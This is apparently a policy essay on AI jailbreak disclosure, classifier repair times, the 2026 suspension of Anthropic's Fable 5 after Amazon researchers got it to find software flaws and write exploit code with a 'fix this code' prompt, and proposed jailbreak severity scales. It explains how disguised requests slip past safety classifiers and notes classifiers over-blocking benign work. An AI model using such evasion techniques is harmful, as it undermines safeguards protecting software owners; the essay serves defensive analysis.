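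Google says a disclosure programme is the wrong solution because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies instead on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found a thumbs-down button that gives no acknowledgement and a legal form that comes with no guarantee of action. Neither has a place to describe the method behind a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute that fixes must take long, since developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Even if fixes do take long, Google would still benefit from hearing about the weaknesses it has to fix.

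The companies had responded to FAR.AI's leaderboard days before the essay appeared. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind told WIRED that jailbreaks differ in severity and that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety. Anthropic's spokesperson credited the company's sustained investment in safeguards. Neither comment addresses how a stranger should report a jailbreak.

Anthropic had by then opened a second channel. When it announced Fable 5's return, it invited security researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks for the model through HackerOne, a website for reporting software flaws, and said it was forming a team to watch its main submission channels around the clock. The new programme pays nothing, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise it because anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement, publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected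 companies. They attribute the difference from the weapons bounty to US government pressure, and want Anthropic to open a similar channel for other kinds of harm. The weapons bounty's published rules still require an application, and Anthropic uses an internal rubric to award the money at its "sole criteria and discretion".

Non-disclosure agreements help keep unrepaired jailbreaks from attackers, but a limited embargo would do that too. Software companies and researchers have used embargoes for decades. The US-based CERT Coordination Center passes reports to every affected company before anyone publishes them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearinghouse for AI. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT's process, but it depends on AI companies choosing to take part.

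Without a neutral body, public claims are also hard to settle. After Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 and Anthropic disagreed, Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* observed that people tend to resolve such disputes more by institutional credibility than by evidence. The clearinghouse would grade reports by a common standard and publish how often people found jailbreaks in each model, how severe they were and how long repairs took. A reviewer needs the jailbreak frequency and repair time to check almost any claim about rapid response.

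### Anthropic's test of rapid repair

When a developer learns of a jailbreak, the usual repair is to train the classifiers on it. Anthropic tested this repair using about 16,000 prompts from its first red-teaming study, split by date into an earlier and a later half. A language model wrote variations on the jailbreaks in the earlier half, and Anthropic trained a classifier on those variations. The share of attacks in the later half that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%.

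Splitting the prompts by date is more realistic than splitting them at random, because a developer can't train on future attacks. But the later prompts came from the same group of testers, who were working on the same questions and had probably settled on favourite techniques. They were also attacking the old classifier. Attackers who faced the new one would notice that their prompts had stopped working and try something else. The test is therefore good evidence that retraining blocks variations of a known technique, but much weaker evidence about what attackers do next.

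Training the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though deployment could take days. In its response plan, Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days, but may need weeks or months to develop a new defence if an attack reveals a fundamental weakness. Training time is therefore a small part of the delay, and none of these figures includes the time before Anthropic learns of the jailbreak.

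Quick retraining also blocked more harmless requests. On the biology questions in GPQA, false positives rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, or about one more refusal for every 28 questions. Anthropic expected to reduce this by adding more harmless biology to the training data. Similarly, with Fable 5 in 2026, the classifier that blocked the reported technique also flagged more routine programming work. A developer that makes frequent, hurried repairs could end up with a model that many customers find useless, unless it also works to remove the added false positives.

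Retraining doesn't prevent jailbreaks caused by bugs in the surrounding software, like the one in Anthropic's first study. Cunningham and colleagues therefore recommend testing the system end to end.

Anthropic expects its safeguards to become more robust as repairs accumulate, because training against one category of jailbreak sometimes helps against entirely different ones. However, *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* cites evidence that detection can get substantially worse when the kinds of attack change. Both can be true, since a classifier may generalise to some new techniques and fail on others. How often each happens determines whether a developer gradually runs out of jailbreaks to repair or has to keep repairing them at the same rate indefinitely.

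### One day in five to ten

Anthropic forecasts that there will be a public universal jailbreak on at most one day in every five to ten. This forecast covers only highly effective jailbreaks that people can readily find with an internet search. It excludes techniques that circulate in a private group, however many people use them.

The forecast depends on how often new jailbreaks appear and how long each one works. If one appears every $T$ days and works for $d$ days, and they don't overlap, the share of days on which one is available is

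$$A = \frac{d}{T}.$$

If a new jailbreak appears every 30 days and each stays open for five days, a jailbreak is open $5/30$ of the time, or one day in six. That is within Anthropic's range. The table shows how the result changes with other invented figures.

| A new public jailbreak every | Each works for | Share of days with one available |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 5 days | 1 in 12 |
| 30 days | 3 days | 1 in 10 |
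| 30 days | 5 days | 1 in 6 |
| 30 days | 10 days | 1 in 3 |
| 10 days | 5 days | 1 in 2 |

Anthropic's repair times fit the forecast only if jailbreaks are rare or most repairs are fast. If every repair took ten days, new jailbreaks could appear at most once every 50 days. A single fundamental weakness that took two months to fix would use up most of a year's allowance.

The average also doesn't show how the days are distributed. An attacker who needs steady advice would keep being interrupted if the 60 days came in short periods spread over a year, but might finish the dangerous part of a project if they came in a row.

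Anthropic has not published a count of such days, so the later evidence is indirect. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but the public had been able to use the model for only about three days before the suspension. Testers had also failed to find one in thousands of hours of work before launch. This shows that such jailbreaks are hard to find, which is only one of the two things the forecast depended on.

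FAR.AI's failure to find a jailbreak in July is better evidence, because the model was back on sale by then and the testers used readily available techniques. Someone who only searched the internet that month would probably not have found one either. But FAR.AI tested only briefly and with static attacks.

However, expert red-teamers found universal jailbreaks for a later version of Anthropic's classifiers, and another study found a technique that got most queries past the biology classifier on three Claude models. Either result would count against the forecast only if enough detail had become public for others to copy the technique before Anthropic blocked it. The forecast covered the models of May 2025, not Fable 5. It may well have come true, but outsiders can't confirm this without knowing when each jailbreak became public and when it stopped working.

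For some other companies, a similar forecast would clearly have failed. In July 2026, an attacker targeting Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly needed to wait for a good opportunity. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of its results, notes that some of the techniques behind its successful attacks take about fifteen minutes to find with a web search.

Anthropic also planned to treat any period when its output classifiers were down and harmful questions got answers as somewhat worse than a period with a public jailbreak. It expected such periods to be rare. The eleven-month gap on its human feedback platforms was not public by the forecast's definition, because access to those platforms was limited. But a count of jailbreaks alone would leave it out.

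### Three policies and a simulation

The hypothetical developer in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues follows three policies.

1. Before release, it tests the model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards, and releases the model only if the estimated risk is below the limit.
2. After release, it keeps testing the safeguards. Red-teamers may spend months on one strategy, search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets with the budget a novice would have.
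3. If a test predicts that the risk will exceed the limit, the developer corrects this within one month. It improves the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access to the model.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the month is arbitrary. To check whether it is short enough, they simulate the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all safeguards useless and the developer can't repair them. Attempts to cause harm begin at random times. Each attacker makes slow progress until the jailbreak appears, then continues from that point at the speed the unguarded model allows. They run the simulation many times and record the average risk.

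In one example, the risk starts to climb when a jailbreak appears and crosses the limit three months later. A developer that responds within one month therefore has time to spare, even if its only remaining option is to withdraw the model.

The three months begin when the jailbreak appears, but the developer's month for repairs begins only when a test reveals the problem, so the developer has at most two months to notice it. That seems like plenty of time for a jailbreak posted on a public forum, but it may not be enough for one that a few people share in secret. The argument therefore depends as much on the share of jailbreaks that monitoring catches as on how fast the developer fixes them.

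The figure also depends on invented inputs. A developer whose estimated risk is just below the limit at release would have much less than three months. Clymer and colleagues assume that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt harm or when they start. But news of a working jailbreak could attract new attackers and prompt others to begin at once, which would push the risk over the limit sooner. A developer could test this by doubling or tripling the assumed number of attempts after the jailbreak appears.

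A response within a month doesn't undo the help people have already received. In the worked example of the uplift model, safeguards make an attacker's work take three times as long. After 90 days with the guarded model, the attacker has a 0.5% chance of success. If the safeguards hold, that rises to about 0.9% over the next 30 days. If a universal jailbreak is available for those 30 days, it rises to about 1.75%, and the attacker keeps that advantage after the safeguards are repaired.

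Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers practise their response before release. A drill would take little effort and would show whether a month is realistic. An outsider could report a staged jailbreak through the public channel, without warning the safeguards team, and measure how long it takes someone to read the report, confirm it and deploy a repair.

### Harm that happens faster than the repair

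The scheme assumes that attackers need the model's help for a long time. Clymer and colleagues leave open the question of harm that takes only a few days.

Some cyberattacks take much less time than fixing a jailbreak. In one example from the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude took at most four hours to find and exploit a flaw. Anthropic may need ten days to adjust its classifiers, and in that time an attacker working at four hours per flaw could do this 60 times in a row, or many more times by running copies in parallel. Someone who needs 90 days of help with a biological weapon would get through only a ninth of the work in the same ten days. A ten-day repair time can therefore support a safety case for biology while adding almost no support to one for cybersecurity.

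A working exploit written by a jailbroken model also outlasts the jailbreak, because the attacker can keep using it without the model. Repairing the classifiers prevents the next exploit, but the existing one remains dangerous until the owners of the affected software fix the flaw. The model's developer can help by warning them. The Cognitive Revolution mentions a case in which Google detected and disrupted an attacker who had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Such threat intelligence can limit the damage even when the model's developer noticed nothing, but someone has to find the exploit before the attacker has made full use of it.

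Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, so the response would begin after much of the damage was done. Immediate action is more valuable when a jailbreak could have such effects but hasn't yet, though the developer then has to act before it can be sure how severe the jailbreak is.

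To act within minutes, the developer needs to prepare its response in advance. It could build a stricter version of its classifiers and switch to it automatically when monitoring detects a suspicious pattern, or route all security work to a weaker model until someone has investigated. But false alarms would interrupt thousands of legitimate users, including people defending networks during an attack, and an attacker who understood the trigger could set it off on purpose.

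For harm that takes only hours, a safety case can't count on detection and repair to keep the risk below the limit. The developer has to show that the real-time safeguards are good enough by themselves, or that vetting keeps attackers away from the most dangerous abilities. This standard is harder to meet for cybersecurity, where outside experts have broken the safeguards of leading models within hours.

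## When should a newly found jailbreak take a model off the market?

If a developer can't fix a jailbreak in time, it can still restrict access to the model or withdraw it. But people find narrow jailbreaks in almost every model, so doing this for every jailbreak would leave no models on sale. Developers need a way to decide which jailbreaks are serious enough to justify these steps. The US government forced Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026. As Anthropic wrote afterwards, developers had no common measure of a jailbreak's severity at the time, and governments had no common standard for when to act.

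### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) repeats the safety argument from the launch. Anthropic's own teams, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations had together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expected people to find narrow jailbreaks and thought someone would probably find a universal one eventually. It had tried to make universal jailbreaks very difficult to produce, and it relied on monitoring to detect and stop attacks that succeeded. It concluded that Fable 5 carried about as much risk as models already on sale.

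The government seems to have accepted this at first. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites a person close to Anthropic who said officials had approved the release after testing.

Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Cai and Haslett (2026) report in the Politico article *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House on 11 June. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions said that the administration had asked the company for feedback.

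For about 24 hours, senior officials pressed Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the company received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Because Anthropic couldn't check nationality, it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

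### What worried the government

The government gave only a very general reason in its letter. According to Reuters, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report, says the letter gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both accounts can be true, because Lutnick named the users he feared but didn't explain what had made misuse more likely since Tuesday.

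Officials who spoke anonymously gave other reasons. Some told Politico they had come to doubt that the safeguards were as secure as Anthropic had suggested. A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed Anthropic's response to the government's concerns. That complaint is about the company's conduct, which has little to do with how much the jailbreak could help an attacker. Relations were already bad because Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Outsiders can't tell how much any of this influenced the decision.

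The jailbreak alone doesn't easily explain the order, which also covered Mythos 5. Users of that model already had it without cyber safeguards, so they had nothing to bypass. A fear that foreign intelligence services would obtain the models better explains why the order covered both. If that was the concern, repairing Fable's classifiers would have addressed only part of it.

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Other experts questioned whether the law applied, because customers use such models remotely and the export rules don't control remote access. The order was also poorly suited to a jailbreak, because nationality doesn't determine whether someone will misuse a model and the order could have kept some of Anthropic's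 foreign engineers from testing a fix.

The government could have made a better public case for acting quickly. On 11 June nobody could be sure how far Amazon's technique could be extended. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. A foreign intelligence service has the staff to develop a small bypass into a larger one, and a cyberattack can be over before a developer finishes retraining a classifier.

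The speed of the discovery is weak evidence of how often similar findings will occur. If findings like Amazon's arrive at a steady average rate and the first comes after two days, a 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from one every 11 weeks to almost two a day. For stronger evidence, officials would have needed to see how many more arrived or to know how many hours Amazon's researchers had spent.

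The government seems never to have published a technical assessment of the jailbreak, the results of its own tests, or the conditions Anthropic had to meet. Amazon's report isn't public either. Almost everything known about the technique comes from Anthropic, which had the most to lose from a long suspension.

### Was the finding serious?

Anthropic's main defence is that Amazon's researchers could have got the same results without Fable 5. It says many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the exploit code, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. On 12 June it described the vulnerabilities as minor, relatively simple and already known.

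If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost no new help with those flaws. The results don't show what the technique could have done with other software. A prompt that gets Fable 5 to find easy flaws in one program might also get it to find difficult flaws in another, where weaker models would fail. Anthropic says the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but the evidence it describes concerns only the flaws in the report.

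A better test would use flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. Testers would apply Amazon's technique to Fable 5 and count how many of these flaws the model found. If it found hardly any, Amazon's finding was minor. If it found most of them, the government would have been right to worry, regardless of what Haiku could do with the original examples. Anthropic has the unguarded model and could run this test quickly.

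Many outsiders sided with Anthropic. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting the company's position. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* calls the jailbreak "minor" at most, while acknowledging very limited knowledge of the specifics. These people understand the field, but their judgements add little independent evidence because few of them can have seen Amazon's report.

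Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards, the department had suspended a model that its own experts considered very well protected. But only Anthropic reports CAISI's verdict. The nearest public confirmation is a post by Lutnick, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, in which he wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" but didn't mention how strong the safeguards were.

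Anthropic's other argument holds up even without its test results. It objected that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't be enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, because the same standard would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers. OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 Sol in July soon supported this objection. Experts had found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing, which would be much stronger grounds for a suspension than a narrow jailbreak.

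But attackers gain more from the same jailbreak when the model is more capable, so the developer of the strongest model can't defend itself just by pointing out that every developer's safeguards can be jailbroken. It has to show that jailbreaks don't give attackers access to the abilities that set its model apart, and Anthropic's public evidence on this is incomplete.

### The repair and the safety margin

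By Anthropic's own count, the new classifier stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says the remaining answers may contain some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as a single filter tuned to one technique, so the 99% figure does not show how well the classifier handles a different disguise.

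The classifiers' intended targets help explain why the technique worked. In July, Anthropic divided cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intended for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, malware, smuggling out stolen data | Block all requests |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
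| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, fixing simple or known flaws | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix any flaws. Techzine reports that the exact prompt was "fix this code". That wording belongs in the benign category, but a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so the answer also gave the researchers information about flaws, which belongs in the low-risk category. The exploit code is harder to excuse because Anthropic's own list puts exploit development in the high-risk category, even though Anthropic calls everything in the report routine defensive work and defenders do write such code to confirm that a flaw is real.

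The harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution form what Anthropic calls a "safety margin". Only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for apparent danger and that truly harmful requests score at least 80. If it blocks everything above 70, an attacker has to reword a harmful request to lower its score by at least 10 points. If it blocks everything above 40, the reduction has to be at least 40 points, and a clumsy disguise no longer works. A jailbreak that gets a request that originally scored 45 past the second classifier has only obtained an answer to a harmless request.

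Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and it thinks that all the jailbreaks reported by 30 June fell within the margin or just beyond it, where the harm is ambiguous. But the margin gives little protection against a disguise as good as Amazon's. If a request looks like ordinary programming, the classifier may score it at 10 even when the answer will be dangerous. Classifiers that also read the answer have a better chance of catching it, because exploit code is still recognizable when the request is disguised.

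A wider safety margin also blocks more harmless requests, as when the new classifier blocked more of programmers' routine work. The rarer attacks are, the more harmless requests it blocks for each attack it stops. Suppose a model receives ten million harmless requests a day and 1,000 harmful ones. A wider margin raises the share of harmful requests blocked from 95% to 99%, and the share of harmless ones from 1% to 3%. It then blocks 40 more harmful requests and 200,000 more harmless ones, or 5,000 for each harmful one. The wider margin is worthwhile if those 40 requests would have led to attacks on hospitals, but clearly not if a search engine could have answered them.

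The Amazon repair may have been closer to the second case. Opus 4.8 answers the requests that the new classifier blocks, and it was among the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses, a blocked user can still use it to find the flaws. The repair helped end the suspension, but it improved security only if Amazon's technique could also have found flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss, which Anthropic denies.

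The wide margin also made a reported jailbreak more likely. Anthropic says that other public models found Amazon's flaws without a bypass, because nothing stopped them. If Anthropic had let Fable 5 search for easy flaws, the researchers would have seen a permitted feature instead of a jailbreak. By September, Anthropic allowed everyone to use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, so much of what counted as a jailbreak in June had become ordinary use. A government that suspends models over any bypass, regardless of what the bypass gives access to, gives developers a reason to block less.

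### Anthropic's severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. The CJS scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores.

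- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models. A jailbreak gets the top score of 4 if it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable answers lower the score, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones.
- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
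- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once they know it.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can learn the technique.

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. This is why it makes sense to add the scores. Suppose that each point on any axis triples the risk. A jailbreak with two points for breadth and one for discoverability then carries

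$$3^2 \times 3^1 = 3^{2+1} = 27$$

times the risk of one with no points on those axes. Adding scores is the same as multiplying risks, and multiplication is right when harm depends on both what a technique can do and how many people can use it.

If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, Anthropic stops scoring and rates it CJS-0, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new adds no risk, however well known or easy to use it is. This needs a special rule because zero points on such a scale normally multiply the risk by one, which leaves the risk unchanged.

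The sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which raters can raise if they think the formula underestimates the danger. They might do so because the model revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, because no repair is possible soon, or because the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another.

This rule limits a developer's ability to play down a finding, but less than it seems to. The developer can't reduce the total afterwards, but it can give capability gain a low score at the start, and a score of zero there ends the process. Raters need to agree in advance which other models and tools to compare with and how to test them.

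Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If someone had jailbroken a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, Anthropic would rate the result as severe. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

A baseline that moves in this way is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond, though it has drawbacks for judging total risk over several years. Withdrawing a model today over its ability to find Log4Shell would protect nobody. The rating also needs a date, because a jailbreak rated critical in June could be trivial by December even if nobody fixes it.

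The Amazon case exposes a flaw in the definition of discoverability. A technique gets the full score if it is public or so easy to find that it might as well be. It gets zero if finding it takes months of specialist work, or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. On 11 June, Amazon's technique arguably qualified for both scores, since it used ordinary wording and its finders had not published it. A cautious rater would give the full score, because the finders' silence doesn't stop other people from typing the same request.

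### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which has almost the same structure. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* notes the strong resemblance but has no confirmation that Anthropic helped write the framework.

| | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | The Forum's version 1.0, November 2026 |
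|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain and breadth | Capability gain and capability scope |
| How easily attackers can use it | Ease of weaponization and discoverability | Ease of deployment and ease of discovery |
| Highest score for capability gain | 4, for expert-level help with severe consequences | 3, for abilities similar to those of the unguarded model |
| Final rating | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |
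| Role of capability gain | Zero ends the scoring | It limits the final rating from below and above |
| Meaning of zero capability gain | Informational finding | No improvement on existing tools; ordinary policies and security practice should deal with it |

The Forum scores all four axes from zero to three. Scope is zero if the jailbreak works for only one action or target and nobody can adapt it, and three if it works unchanged for at least two unrelated kinds of attack, such as finding flaws and writing malware. Ease of deployment is zero if an expert has to steer the model throughout, and three if a novice can launch an automated attack with little effort. Ease of discovery is zero if finding the technique takes a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure, and three if anyone can look it up.

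The two frameworks define the top score for capability gain differently. In Anthropic's draft, the rater asks how much the answers would help an expert. The Forum's rater asks how much of the unguarded model's ability survives the jailbreak. This is easier to measure, because testers can run the unguarded and jailbroken models on the same tasks. But a model that is only slightly better than existing tools, and so gives attackers little, could get the top score if the jailbreak preserves all of its ability. The Forum's version needs a careful comparison with other tools to prevent this.

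Neither framework is ready to be used to settle disputes. According to Kumari, in *Explained*, the Forum will test version 1.0 on different jailbreaks and accept comments until 21 December 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum advises against relying on this version in the meantime. Both frameworks cover only cyber jailbreaks. A framework for biology would need different axes, since how easily a jailbreak can be weaponized there depends on laboratory work as well as prompting.

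### Scoring Amazon's finding

The scores below are the author's reading of the public accounts, on the Forum's scale of zero to three. The first column gives the scores if Anthropic is right about what the technique can reach. The second gives the scores if the technique could also have revealed some flaws that only Fable 5 can find.

| Axis | If Anthropic is right | If the technique reaches further | Reason |
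|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 2 | Weaker models found the reported flaws; nobody has published results for harder ones |
| Capability scope | 1 | 1 | It worked on several flaws, but for essentially one kind of task |
| Ease of deployment | 2 | 2 | The prompt was simple, but an attacker would have to turn most of the findings into attacks |
| Ease of discovery | 3 | 3 | The wording was ordinary, and the press later reported it |

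On the first reading, the jailbreak is trivial because attackers gain nothing from it, even though it scores six points on the other axes. On the second, it scores eight of twelve points, which would justify an urgent repair and perhaps temporary limits on access. Neither reading justifies taking the model away from hundreds of millions of people for 18 days, since the jailbreak worked for one kind of task and Anthropic could train a classifier to detect it.

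The scores also show that the two sides should have spent their first day jointly testing the technique on difficult flaws, which would have been more useful than a series of tense phone calls. Three of the axes were hardly in doubt, and the test would have settled most of the fourth.

### Which finding should trigger what?

The response to a jailbreak should depend on how long it keeps working as well as its severity rating, because both affect the total harm. A hypothetical jailbreak that causes ten units of expected harm a day but works for only an hour would cause about 0.4 units in total, while one that causes one unit a day but takes 60 days to repair would cause 60. The second might be the better reason to withdraw the model even if its severity rating is lower.

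When nobody yet knows how serious a finding is, a short suspension can be reasonable. Let $p$ be the probability that the jailbreak is serious, $h$ the extra harm per day if it is, and $c$ the daily cost of suspending the model. A suspension is worth its cost while

$$p \times h > c.$$

If a serious jailbreak would do 50 times as much extra harm per day ($h$) as a suspension costs ($c$), suspending the model makes sense when the probability $p$ that the jailbreak is serious is above 2%. Suppose officials start with a probability of 10% and a day of testing lowers it to 0.5%. They were right to suspend the model and should now restore it. The extra harm $h$ includes only what attackers couldn't do with other tools, so if weaker models give the same help, $h$ is close to zero and even a one-day suspension achieves almost nothing. The cost $c$ includes harm to defenders who lose access to the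 model.

This reasoning could justify a pause on 12 June, when the facts were uncertain. It gives much less support for continuing the pause over the following two and a half weeks, unless officials had evidence they haven't published.

A developer can work out most of its responses before release by asking which claim in the safety case each kind of finding would undermine. Anthropic had said at launch that people would find narrow jailbreaks, so finding one didn't contradict its argument, but a narrow jailbreak that reached abilities no other model offers would have contradicted its claim that Fable 5 was about as risky as existing models. A safety case for a model like Fable 5 could include a table such as this one.

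| Finding | First response | If that fails or takes too long |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow jailbreak to help that other models already give | Repair it in a routine update | Keep the model on sale |
| Narrow jailbreak to help that only this model gives | Block that kind of request within a day and search stored conversations for earlier use | Restrict the domain to vetted users |
| Universal jailbreak that took experts great effort and remains secret | Repair it within days and recalculate the risk | Restrict the domain to vetted users |
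| Universal jailbreak that anyone can look up | Send all requests in the domain to a weaker model within hours | Withdraw the model |
| Serious jailbreaks that appear faster than the developer can repair them | Restrict the domain to vetted users | Withdraw the model until a new defence passes testing |

The developer should base the time limits on the risk estimate. For cyberattacks that take hours, it may have to restrict access before investigating.

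The intermediate responses are much less disruptive than withdrawal because they keep the model available for everything else. But they work only if the developer can recognise requests in the affected domain, and Amazon's technique succeeded because a request about security looked like ordinary programming. To be sure of stopping such disguised requests, Anthropic might have had to send all programming requests to Opus 4.8, which for many customers would have been close to withdrawing Fable 5. A developer should therefore test its fallback against disguised requests before relying on it. If the fallback fails, the options in the second column of the table are unavailable in practice, and the developer will have to withdraw the model sooner.

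So far, Anthropic has linked a response only to the most severe jailbreaks on its severity scale, and it hasn't said which level would lead it to restrict or withdraw a model. Its wider safety framework also sets no required level of resistance to cyber jailbreaks, although Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic the highest overall grade of any company, partly because that framework is comparatively established. In June, neither side could cite a published threshold that Fable 5 had or hadn't crossed.

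### Who should decide?

Nobody involved in June was a neutral judge of how serious the jailbreak was, because they all had an interest in the outcome. Anthropic had just filed confidentially to go public, with a valuation above $900 billion. The government was in a political fight with the company, and Amazon was an investor in it. This doesn't mean that anyone acted in bad faith.

Letting developers decide is fast, because they can change their classifiers or switch off a model without asking anyone. But it also tends to produce lenient severity ratings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release, yet companies still contest the severity of its findings, set repair times unilaterally and don't guarantee that they will act.

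Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. It has also promised officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to help with their tests, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. Earlier access may help less than it seems because, according to Reuters' source, the government had tested and approved Fable 5, then reversed its position within days. Officials had apparently not settled what kind of later finding would change their minds.

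Responsibility for the decision could be divided according to how fast and how reversible each step is. A named executive at the developer who has no responsibility for sales could order any restriction immediately, and would have to order one when a finding matches the table. Independent testers would then have a few days to reproduce the jailbreak and rate it. CAISI has the expertise to do this, but it belongs to the department that issued the June order, so a body outside the department would be more credible. The government could order a withdrawal if the developer refused to follow the independent rating.

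Such an order should come with a technical reason the developer can check, an expiry date, and a test the model must pass to return to the market. Lutnick's order applied "until further notice" and contained no such test. Anthropic patched the model against one technique and the government lifted the controls, but other developers learned little about what they would have to do in the same position. Techzine suggests that the episode had already made OpenAI cautious enough to release GPT-5.6 in stages.
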